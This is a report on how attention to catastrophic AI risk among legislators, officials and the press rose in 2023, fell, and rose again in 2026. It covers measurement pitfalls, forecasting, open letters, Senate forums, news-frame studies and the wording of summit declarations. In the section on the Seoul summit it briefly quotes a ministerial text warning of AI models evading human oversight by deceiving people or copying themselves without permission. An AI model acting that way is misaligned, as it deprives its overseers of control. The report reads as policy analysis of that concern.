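# How fast elite attention to AI risk changes, and whether forecasters can anticipate it

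## What elite attention to AI risk is and how it is measured

Elite attention to AI risk is how much the people who shape policy and expert debate talk about the dangers of AI, and how highly they rank those dangers among their other concerns. Since late 2022 it has risen, fallen and risen again. In November 2023 the British government hosted an international meeting called the AI Safety Summit. When the series reached Paris in early 2025, the meeting was called the AI Action Summit, and US Vice President JD Vance told the audience, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, the policy adviser Jess Whittlestone calls this name change perhaps the best illustration of how far policymakers' interest can shift. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone within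 the decade. Within days, dozens of members of the US Congress were calling for urgent action, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Representative Greg Casar wrote, "This is an emergency," according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

Whether these changes follow a pattern, and whether anyone could have seen them coming, depends a good deal on what one counts.

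### Attention, belief and action

In this report, the elite are people whose views directly shape policy or expert debate: legislators, senior officials, business leaders, journalists at major outlets, AI researchers and the staff of AI laboratories. Attention, which political scientists also call salience, is how much such a group talks about or prioritises an issue, whatever its members believe about it. Belief is how likely or severe a person thinks a danger is, and researchers usually measure it with surveys. Action means the resulting laws and institutions. A swing is a large rise or fall in measured attention or belief within about a year.

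AI risk here mostly means catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many discussions of AI, including many worried ones, are about other issues, such as jobs, faked videos and electricity bills.

In September 2026, attention to AI risk was very high, but belief and action did not always follow. One senior Democrat, the party's ranking member on a House committee, told Solender anonymously that the researcher who had resigned was simply wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a new select committee on AI, partly because it would spare the member's own staff from having to learn the subject. So a person can talk about a danger without believing in it, and can favour an institution for reasons that have little to do with attention or belief.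 Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the coming recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, but Congress stalled, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). A smaller step followed in November, when 26 House members founded a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which Smalley (2026) described in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. If the caucus survives after attention falls, it will count as a lasting effect, meaning the laws, institutions, budgets and legislators' recorded positions that remain after a spike in attention has passed.

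Attention can also rise while beliefs stay the same. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world rose from 1,247 to 2,175, and AI bills in the US Congress rose from 88 to 181, according to *Policy and Governance*, a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI researchers before and after ChatGPT's release, fourteen months apart. They asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% in both years, and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. The 2023 respondents had noticed AI's progress, since they expected human-level machine performance 13 to 48 years sooner than the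 2022 respondents had, depending on the wording of the question.

The comparison is flawed because it sets legislators' statements against researchers' estimates. Officials' beliefs did change over the same period. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and the share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, with a larger jump among Republicans (43% to 68%). Neither question mentioned extinction, so these officials may have been thinking of surveillance and misinformation, which most of them expected to increase. People new to a subject also probably have more room to change their minds than people who work on it, and about half of the officials felt too poorly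 informed to make decisions about AI.

### The measures and their errors

The easiest way to measure attention is to count words, but the result depends on the word list. The AI Index counts mentions of AI, so a speech about subsidies for data centres adds as much to the total as a speech about human extinction. A count of bills also doesn't show which way policy is heading. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that US states passed a record number of AI-related bills while federal policy shifted toward deregulation.

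Counts for a given year can also change between editions of the Index. The older edition counted 2,175 legislative mentions for 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025), which covers 75 countries, gives 1,557 for 2023 and 1,889 for 2024. Comparing the old 2023 figure with the new 2024 figure would produce a spurious 13% fall that readers would find hard to notice. The newer edition's own figures show a 21% rise.

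The losses are larger for news articles. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied coverage in six countries from January 2022 to October 2024. They searched for 40 keywords, 31 drawn from frequent phrases in *New York Times* articles about AI and nine from reports in a database of AI failures. The search returned 921,057 links. Removing press-release sites, news aggregators and other outlets missing from a standard list of news sources left 178,172. The team could retrieve the text of only 31,252 of these, or 17.5%, because the other pages were no longer available or required payment or registration. This is a problem for studying elite attention because many of the newspapers that officials read charge for access. It is also a problem for measuring changes over time, because older links are more likely to be dead. Counts of retrievable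 articles therefore tend to favor recent months and can show a rise in coverage that didn't happen.

Allaham and colleagues then had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o summarise the harms in each article and sort them into seven categories. Its sorting agreed well with that of human coders (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 would mean no false hits and no misses). The categories are a bigger problem for measuring attention to catastrophic risk, because none is specific to it. The closest, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", covered 20% of the US articles, but within it left-leaning outlets wrote about weak chatbot guardrails while right-leaning outlets wrote about the end of humankind.

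A different approach grades each politician on what he or she has said. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, had Anthropic's language model Claude assign the first round of grades to every member of Congress, then checked nearly all the senators by hand and the House less thoroughly. Human checking can catch misread statements, but it is harder to correct for the gap between a public remark and a settled view. For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members into "critical", "positive" and "mixed", without a language model, and then wrote to their offices. About a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" as a result. One of them, Representative Dave Min, had said at a roundtable that unaddressed AI disruption might bring a revolution. When asked directly, Min sent a statement that praised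 the innovation before listing the worries. It isn't obvious which is closer to what Min believes, but the episode shows that a grade depends on the occasion of the remark, and months when AI gets more attention provide more occasions for strong remarks. Only 48 members gave an interview or a statement, so most of the labels were never checked this way.

The texts that governments agree at summits are more authoritative than either of these for some purposes, but they are the outcome of bargaining. A sentence about catastrophe can disappear because one delegation objects, even if every other delegation is as worried as before, and the host has much influence over the title and agenda. Whittlestone lists several possible reasons for the change between 2023 and 2025, including changes of government, other urgent business and a stronger sense of international competition. Any of these could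 have contributed even if no official had lowered their estimate of the danger. Summits are also too infrequent to show precisely when attention shifted.

Surveys are the main way to measure belief, but their samples and wording tend to change from one survey to the next. Either change can shift the results more than a year of events does. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances", and others about the same outcomes caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable, yet its median estimate was 10% in both years, twice the median for the first. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked.

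The choice of sample can have an even larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% when the audience at a public event at Harvard answered a question adapted from the 5% one. People who choose to attend an event on AI extinction are not a representative sample, and AI capabilities had also advanced since the earlier survey. Even the large researcher survey got answers from only 15% of the people it reached. Surveying the same people again would avoid the problem of a changing sample, but would leave few respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) includes 49 researchers who took part in both 2016 and 2019. Their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence appeared to slip from 2062 to 2076, but the difference was not statistically significant.

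Rankings carry an error that no amount of careful sampling removes, because a rank depends on everything else in the list. Suppose executives score AI at 5 out of 7 for severity in two successive years, and score war at 4 in the first year and 6 in the second. AI drops a place although nobody has become any calmer about it. The same applies in weaker form to Gallup's most-important-problem question, a regular open question asking Americans to name the country's most important problem. A surge in inflation will crowd out other answers. (That question measures the public in any case, and bears on elites only indirectly.)

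Prediction markets let people bet on an outcome, and the price serves as a probability. They update by the hour, but their weaknesses are thin trading and narrow questions. In a market with little money in it, one confident trader can shift the price several points, and a journalist may then report one person's view as a general change in expectations. Narrow questions are the bigger problem for measuring elite attention. Markets need questions with a clear resolution, such as whether Congress will pass a certain kind of bill by a certain date, and these measure expected action rather than attention. Solender noted that in September 2026 the House had four days of sitting left before the November election. The price in a market on whether an AI safety law would pass before election day would reasonably have stayed near zero, even in the week when Congress talked about the subject more than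 it ever had.

### Stock and flow

Many of the figures in circulation about Congress count the members who have ever made a certain kind of statement. Such a total is a stock, while the number of speeches, press releases or distinct speakers in a given month is a flow. Only the flow can show a decline in attention, because a cumulative total cannot fall.

If N(t) is the number of legislators who speak of the danger for the first time in period t, then the stock of legislators who have ever spoken of it is S(t) = S(t−1) + N(t). Because N(t) is never negative, S(t) never falls. Suppose 40 members of a legislature speak of AI catastrophe in 2023, nobody does in 2024 or 2025, and 60 new members do in 2026. The stock over the four years is 40, 40, 40 and 100, while the number of members speaking each year is 40, 0, 0 and 60, or a little more if some of the earlier speakers return. Someone who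 saw only the stock would conclude that interest held steady and then grew, and would miss the two-year collapse in the annual count.

Amram's tally of 42 senators in the next Congress who have made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously is a stock in this sense. It can shrink if members lose their seats or a grader revises a grade, but not merely because senators stop discussing the risk. Such a tally measures how many legislators have gone on record, and that lasting record is of some use to anyone who later needs their votes. A rise in the tally doesn't establish whether Congress is talking about the danger more than it was a year ago.

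The number of new names per month roughly measures a flow instead of a stock. But new names must become rarer as fewer members remain who have never spoken on the subject, even if those already on the list speak about it constantly.

Capitol Releases, a website that tracks the press releases of all 100 senators, provides a proper flow measure. It charts weekly mentions of chosen terms since January 2025 and counts each release once, however often the term appears in it. The series can fall, but it will do so every August for reasons unrelated to AI, and a single senator with a busy press office can push it up. Counting distinct speakers per month and comparing each month with the same month a year earlier corrects most of these distortions.

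### What a forecaster would have to predict

A swing in attention has a direction, a size, a time and a duration, and a forecast may get some of these right and miss the others. Direction is the easiest to get right, because attention that has recently fallen can only stay low, fall further or recover, and someone who keeps predicting recovery will eventually be right. Writing after the Paris summit, Whittlestone suggested that political interest in AI safety might pick up "in the coming months", possibly after an incident such as a startling new capability or a conspicuous failure. This forecast gives a direction, a possible cause and a loose date, but no size, duration or probability, so nobody could have scored it as wrong. Whittlestone was advising people to be ready, which didn't require a number.

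A forecaster counts as having anticipated a swing only if they published a forecast beforehand that named the measure, a threshold, a deadline and a probability. An example would be a 30% chance that at least 50 members of Congress speak of human extinction from AI in a single month before the end of 2026. A standard way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, the 30% forecaster scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, and one who gave it 5% scores about 0.90. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The natural baseline is a forecast that next year will look like this one, which is hard to beat in quiet years but misses the turning points. A rise in 2023, a retreat and a second rise make only three swings, so it is hard to tell a skilled forecaster from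 a lucky one.

Forecasts that depend on a trigger require both the probability that the trigger occurs and the probability that attention rises if it does. People tend to give only the second. The outcry of September 2026 followed a resignation, not a new capability or a failure of an AI system, so a forecaster who expected one of those to raise attention would have correctly predicted the rise but not its cause.

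Duration gets the least thought of the four but may matter most in practice. A legislature needs months to hold hearings and draft a bill, so three weeks of high attention can help only existing proposals, while a year leaves time to develop new ones.

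## The rise of 2023: from ChatGPT to the extinction statement

The first swing in elite attention began with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, a chatbot anyone could try for free, on 30 November 2022. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop quickly.

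The letter raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs as well as "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity, so readers could not tell from a signature which of these worried the signer. According to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and critic of the letter, writing in Techdirt's *2023* (2023), many signatories did not think AI threatened human existence and wanted to draw attention to other risks.

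The next text was much narrower, a single sentence published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside other large-scale dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta signed. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble explained that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to open up discussion. So the organisers were trying to raise attention at least as much as to change beliefs.

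### Washington and London respond

A week later the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues from both parties invited all senators to three briefings on AI, one of them classified. The announced questions, none of them about catastrophe, were where AI stood, how the United States could keep its lead, and how the US military and its adversaries were using the technology, according to Axios' *Senators to hold AI briefings* (2023). The first briefing was on 13 June and the third in late July, when senators heard from government experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators hear from government officials at Schumer's third briefing on AI* (2023).

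The four senators date their collaboration to early in the 118th Congress, which began in January 2023, so the extinction statement can't have started it. Schumer's case for safety also had little to do with extinction. When he launched a policy framework on 21 June (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks to Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*), he put encouraging innovation first and argued that people who doubted AI's safety would slow its development.

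Schumer then promised a series of closed "Insight Forums", because ordinary committee hearings would not be enough. That summer, the consultancy ML Strategies circulated a list of planned topics that included "guarding against doomsday scenarios". The forums took place between September and December, and the session closest to that topic had the milder title "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". The four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, counted more than 150 experts at the nine forums.

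Britain gave catastrophic risks more prominence. In June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety for the autumn. The organisers focused on deliberate misuse of the most capable models and loss of control over them. They left bias and misinformation mainly to national governments and existing international bodies, though they said they did not mean to play those harms down. The preparations led to the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023.

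### What changed in the news

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles published by 18 of the most visited English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. The articles contain 49,120 sentences that mention AI. Media attention rose tenfold according to the abstract, but the monthly averages in the results are 132 articles before the launch and 842 after, a little over a sixfold rise. The sixfold figure is safer, because six months at each of those rates add up to almost exactly the number of articles in the dataset.

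To see how the coverage changed, the team used frame semantics, a theory in which words call up stock situations, or frames, with roles to fill. The word "warning" calls up the Warning frame, which has a speaker and a topic. In a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, the artists are the speaker and the use of such images is the topic. The researchers used a program trained on a hand-built dictionary of frames to label every sentence, and it found 420,155 frames. They then picked 19 frames related to danger and compared how often each appeared before and after the launch. Unlike ordinary sentiment analysis, this method can distinguish an article in which somebody warns about AI from one that merely has a gloomy tone.

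At least one danger frame appeared in 37.7% of articles before ChatGPT's launch and 44.8% after it. The individual frames changed very differently. The table gives Ryazanov and colleagues' counts for six of them and, to adjust for growth in coverage, the change in each frame's share of all frames.

| Frame | Before launch | After launch | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 37 | 845 | × 3.0 |
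| Risky situation | 116 | 1,644 | × 1.9 |
| Being at risk | 110 | 1,156 | × 1.4 |
| Killing | 45 | 430 | × 1.3 (not significant) |
| Destroying | 25 | 212 | × 1.1 (not significant) |
| Catastrophe | 65 | 442 | × 0.9 (not significant) |

Warnings and talk of risk grew much faster than coverage of AI as a whole, while words about killing and catastrophe grew about as fast as that coverage. Artificial general intelligence, the usual term for a machine that matches people across most tasks, appeared in about 1.9% of articles in both periods. A reader of the general news would still have seen all these subjects far more often, because there was so much more coverage of AI. The frames are an imperfect measure of attention to catastrophic AI risk, since any disaster mentioned in the same sentence as AI can count toward the Catastrophe frame.

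Two of the researchers also read 400 sentences containing a danger frame, half from each period. One found that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other found 31% and 67.5%. Specific abuses, such as fraud with convincing emails and cheating in exams, accounted for much of the increase. Vague threats, where the writer didn't say what the dangers of AI were, roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of sentences by one researcher's coding and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

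Alarm did not take over all coverage of AI. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* points out that several studies found coverage remained industry-led on the whole. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of the *New York Times* and two leading Dutch and Brazilian newspapers up to September 2023, which found more critical reporting than earlier research had suggested. The choice of outlets may explain part of the disagreement. Ryazanov and colleagues excluded subscription sites, including the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, so their figures describe what the general public could read better than what officials did read.

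### The launch and the letters

ChatGPT's launch clearly increased general coverage of AI. The number of articles began to climb at the end of November 2022, sixteen weeks before the pause letter. On most of the 18 sites, between half and three-quarters of the later articles mention ChatGPT.

The effect of the letters is much harder to isolate. The dataset ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, and the analysis treats the six months after ChatGPT's launch as a single period. The pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google in early May to speak freely about AI's dangers probably produced some of the extra warnings. Estimating how many would require splitting the period at 22 March, which would be easy with the same data.

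The evidence that the letters influenced elites is more direct, though it consists of examples rather than counts. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts this with the Commission's 2021 documents, which did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. Because her wording came from the statement, it seems likely that ChatGPT's launch created the audience and the letters brought catastrophe into official speech. It remains unproven whether the letters also increased the share of AI news about catastrophe.

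In Sweden, the argument about AI started before either letter. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, studied who leads that debate. They drew on agenda-setting research, which holds that the press influences which subjects people think about more than it influences their opinions. They found 74 opinion articles about AI in Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023, and had three academics sort them by whether the core argument concerned a present risk, a long-term or existential risk, or no risk. Articles became much more frequent from January 2023, and those on present risks increased most. One article accusing the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette was published on 18 February, a month before the pause letter.

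Only 11 of the 74 articles were about long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of those. Politicians contributed about a dozen articles, none of which were about long-term risk, and most were not about risk at all. The computer scientists in the sample also avoided long-term risk. With numbers this small, the work of a few energetic people can look like a national trend, but the politicians' silence is striking in a country where parties have traditionally led opinion on technical matters. Swedish politicians may have discussed the subject outside the opinion pages, or they may have been content to leave AI law to the European Union.

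### Differences by country and political leaning

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined AI coverage in English-language outlets in 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles in which a language model found some harm from AI, 7.24% mentioned existential risk, compared with 50.6% for harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% for legal harms, such as breaches of privacy. About 1,180 articles therefore mentioned existential risk, less than 3% of all the AI articles the team retrieved. The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). The model classified harms with only moderate accuracy, so these small gaps are weak evidence.

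The six-country study by Allaham and colleagues shows why equal counts of articles can hide disagreement about what counts as bias. Right-leaning US outlets covered discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of articles, compared with 24.9% for left-leaning outlets. But right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted the founding fathers as people of colour, while left-leaning outlets complained that mortgage algorithms turned down applicants of colour. A legislator from either side could truthfully say that the press was full of stories about AI bias, and mean something the other side would reject.

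### How quickly it fell back

No known count tracks catastrophe coverage month by month past 2023. The 27-country data run to October 2024, but the published figures pool all three years. How fast coverage fell is therefore unknown, and accounts of the fall rest on judgement. Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt's *2024* (2024) that "AI panic reached a peak and then fell down", but cited political outcomes rather than measures of attention, namely the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill and the incoming Trump administration's lack of interest.

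Petitions give a crude substitute. According to Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, the pause letter had more than 30,000 signatures after a year. The counter later stood at 31,810, so few people signed after the first year, which is normal for an old petition. Later appeals by the same organisation, the Future of Life Institute, may be more informative. By its own totals, a February 2024 open letter on several existential threats, including AI, drew 2,672 signatures, and a September 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence drew 134,015. The three texts asked for different things, and a campaign's budget affects its total, so this series is only rough evidence of a dip and a recovery.

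Companies' broader worry about AI kept growing. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that the share of company annual reports mentioning any risk from AI rose from 4.8% in 2022 to 9.8% in 2023, 30.4% in 2024 and 41.2% in 2025. These reports lag behind events, since most of those published in 2023 covered financial years that ended in 2022. Even so, the largest jump came in 2024, when the Senate was losing interest in catastrophic AI risk.

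The Senate's retreat is visible in the road map for legislation that the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published in May 2024, five months after the last forum. The introduction lists "potential doomsday scenarios" among the reasons the senators had come together, but the proposals begin with money for innovation, rising to at least $32 billion a year outside defence. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, the road map and its accompanying material mentioned existential risks just once, in a note that some participants in one briefing feared severe harm. The phrase in the introduction brings the count to at least two, which is still low. Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues had proposed federal oversight of the largest models that April, but Romney thought it unlikely to pass that year because "we move as slow as molasses".

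### The charge of distraction

Critics objected to extinction talk almost as soon as it started. Six days after the Swedish article about Russian roulette, the same newspaper ran a reply whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". One of the reply's authors also worked on the study by Bruinsma and colleagues, where someone else classified the reply. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and co-authors responded to the pause letter by calling for a focus on concrete present harms, and an editorial in the journal *Nature* took the same position.

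Some critics go further and argue that the talk served the companies. Kayser-Bril, who writes for the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, compares the AI industry with tobacco firms, which defended themselves by sowing doubt about evidence of harm. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives found it more useful to exaggerate future dangers, because this made present ones look small and made the technology's makers seem the only people able to control it. The executives who called for a pause continued their own AI work. Von der Leyen praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed moments after she repeated the extinction statement.

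Those facts fit the theory, but they also fit a simpler one, in which executives feared the technology but feared losing to competitors more. The first theory also does not easily explain why some companies took the opposite line. According to Roll Call, IBM's privacy chief told a Senate forum that AI was not an existential risk and that the country did not need a licensing regime for it. IBM argued against regulation by denying the danger. Techdirt, meanwhile, blames extinction talk for rules it considers too strict in Europe's AI Act and the California bill. Such talk may have helped some firms and hurt others, but it can hardly have both protected the industry from regulation and been its heaviest burden.

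*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested experimentally whether talk of extinction displaces concern about present harms. The 10,800 participants consistently put bias, misinformation and job losses ahead of extinction, according to a summary by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. The University of Zurich reported that people remained aware of present threats even after reading apocalyptic warnings.

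This is a good answer to the charge as it applies to readers, who can worry about two things at once. It doesn't settle the matter for elites, because committees have limited time for hearings. However, the available evidence on the 2023 agenda gives the critics little support. News sentences about specific abuses of AI increased along with vague warnings, and one of the Senate's nine forums was about safeguarding against AI risks, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

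## How the agreed texts of the AI summits changed, 2023 to 2026

Governments met in Seoul for the second international AI summit in May 2024, the same month the Senate working group published its road map. The agreed texts of these summits show what a large group of governments was willing to sign at each point, from the peak of 2023 through the retreat that followed.

### Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

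The first text is *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). It lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. Its strongest sentence states that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable AI models. The declaration also lists "issues of control" among the sources of substantial risk. It refers to "future international AI Safety Summits", though none of the next three summits had "safety" in its name.

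At Seoul, leaders and ministers issued separate texts, and the ministers' text was more specific about risk. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), which made safety one of three related goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity. Its strongest wording on risk is "the broad range of risks from AI". The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement, reprinted in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024). It contains the most specific description of losing control of AI in any of these texts, saying that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which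 risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China signed neither text, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that it did not rule out taking part in future.

The Paris text of February 2025 is titled *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. China signed this time, while the United States and Britain did not. The signatories commended the earlier summits' work on safety, but the only risks they named were those "to information integrity", which roughly means disinformation. The statement does not include the thresholds promised in Seoul.

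The two refusals are hard to interpret as evidence about safety, because the Paris text also covers gender equality, energy use and a larger role for the United Nations, any of which could have put off the new US administration. Britain complained that the text lacked "practical clarity". Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* took the refusal as a hint that Britain wanted innovation free of regulation, but a government that wanted firmer commitments could have made the same complaint.

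Far more governments signed the New Delhi text of February 2026. At first 86 countries had signed, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). The version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia, and two international organisations. The text was easy to sign, since it contains the word "voluntary" ten times and no sentence about severe risk. The closest is a remark that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The Bletchley signatories had used almost the same wording, but about "potential risks", and had called the work "especially urgent". Whoever drafted the New Delhi sentence may well have been working from the Bletchley one.

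### A word count, and how easily it changes

The table gives a hand count of the words "safety", "risk", "catastrophic" and "control", made for this comparison because no published count seems to exist. It includes plurals and compounds such as "risk-based", but not "safe". The count leaves out titles and lists of signatories. The rate is uses per 1,000 words, so Bletchley's 33 uses in 1,135 words give 29.1.

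| Text | Words (approx.) | Safety | Risk | Catastrophic | Control | Uses per 1,000 words | Without "risk" | Without "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 1,135 | 12 | 18 | 1 | 2 | 29.1 | 13.2 | 18.5 |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 680 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 5.9 |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 1,770 | 20 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 23.7 | 11.3 | 12.4 |
| Paris, 2025 | 800 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
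| New Delhi, 2026 | 915 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paris and New Delhi have the lowest rates whichever word one drops, so the decline after 2024 does not depend on the list. The size of the fall between Bletchley and Seoul depends heavily on it. The rate in the Seoul leaders' text is 39% lower than at Bletchley on all four words, 11% lower without "risk", and 68% lower without "safety". The choice of which word to drop can therefore determine whether the retreat appears to have begun by May 2024. The choice of text matters too, since the fall on all four words is 18% in the ministers' text.

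"Catastrophic", the word closest to the subject, hardly affects the result because it appears once in all five texts. The count misses the passage about models evading human oversight, because the ministers described loss of control without using the word "control". It also counts every use equally, although two of the four uses of "safety" in the Paris text refer to earlier summits.

"Security" is a more serious omission. The New Delhi text uses "secure" or "security" 4.4 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.9 in the Bletchley text, all from a reference to food security. By 2025 some Republicans suspected that talk of "AI safety" was a cover for a progressive social agenda, the journalist Jakub Kraus writes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025). He quotes Senator Ted Cruz attacking "so-called 'safety' standards" linked to censorship. Diplomats who wanted an American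 signature had reason to avoid the word "safety", whatever they thought of the danger. But the new vocabulary doesn't explain the whole decline, because the New Delhi signatories didn't describe any severe danger when they wrote about security either.

### The same retreat elsewhere

The G7, a group of seven large advanced democracies, made a similar change. In October 2023 the leaders acknowledged "the need to manage risks" in the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (G7, 2023). Their June 2025 statement on AI, agreed at Kananaskis in Canada, does not contain the word "safety", as Kraus pointed out. The risks the leaders did mention were "disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution" (G7, 2025), which is largely a worry about having too little AI.

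*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) found that digital matters made up 47% of all the commitments in the G7 leaders' 2025 Kananaskis declarations, a share that had grown at every summit since 2009. The leaders gave digital technology the most attention in the year they wrote least about the dangers of AI. In June 2026, at Evian in France, the digital share fell but some of the language about risk returned. The leaders cited the rapid advance of the most capable models, and asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss "potential risks arising from artificial intelligence". They also met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in a session that dealt partly with cyberterrorism and national security. None of these statements or discussions concerned human extinction.

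The break was more abrupt in the United States. Just before the Bletchley summit, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about safety, the Washington Examiner reported in *JD Vance praises AI as 'most promising' technology seen 'in generations'*. Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety", attacked European regulation and argued that restrictions could paralyse a very promising technology. He added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", a line that Hodges (2025) quoted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. The speech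 is good evidence of the administration's priorities, but weaker evidence of how dangerous Vance thought AI was.

On 14 February, three days after the speech, Britain announced that its AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. This was not quite accurate, because Kraus notes that the institute gave up an earlier commitment to study bias and misinformation. People who worry mainly about catastrophe could see that as a sharper focus, but it was a loss for those who worry about discrimination.

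The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later. Its new duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so it moved further from its original purpose than the British body had.

### Explanations and their timing

France had chosen the name "AI Action Summit" by 21 May 2024, when the Seoul leaders used it in the last paragraph of their declaration. This was before Britain changed its government in July and Americans elected Trump in November. Kraus traces France's shift to late 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed rules in the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Only 18 months earlier, France had proposed extending the law to such models.

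Changes of government therefore can't have started the retreat. They do account for much of what happened in 2025, since the end of the Biden order, the American refusal to sign in Paris and the renaming of the US institute all came after Trump took office. The British case is less clear. Labour had been in power for seven months before it renamed its institute, so the change of party probably didn't prompt the renaming. Vance's speech probably came too shortly before the renaming to have prompted it either, but British ministers had known for three months that Trump would be president.

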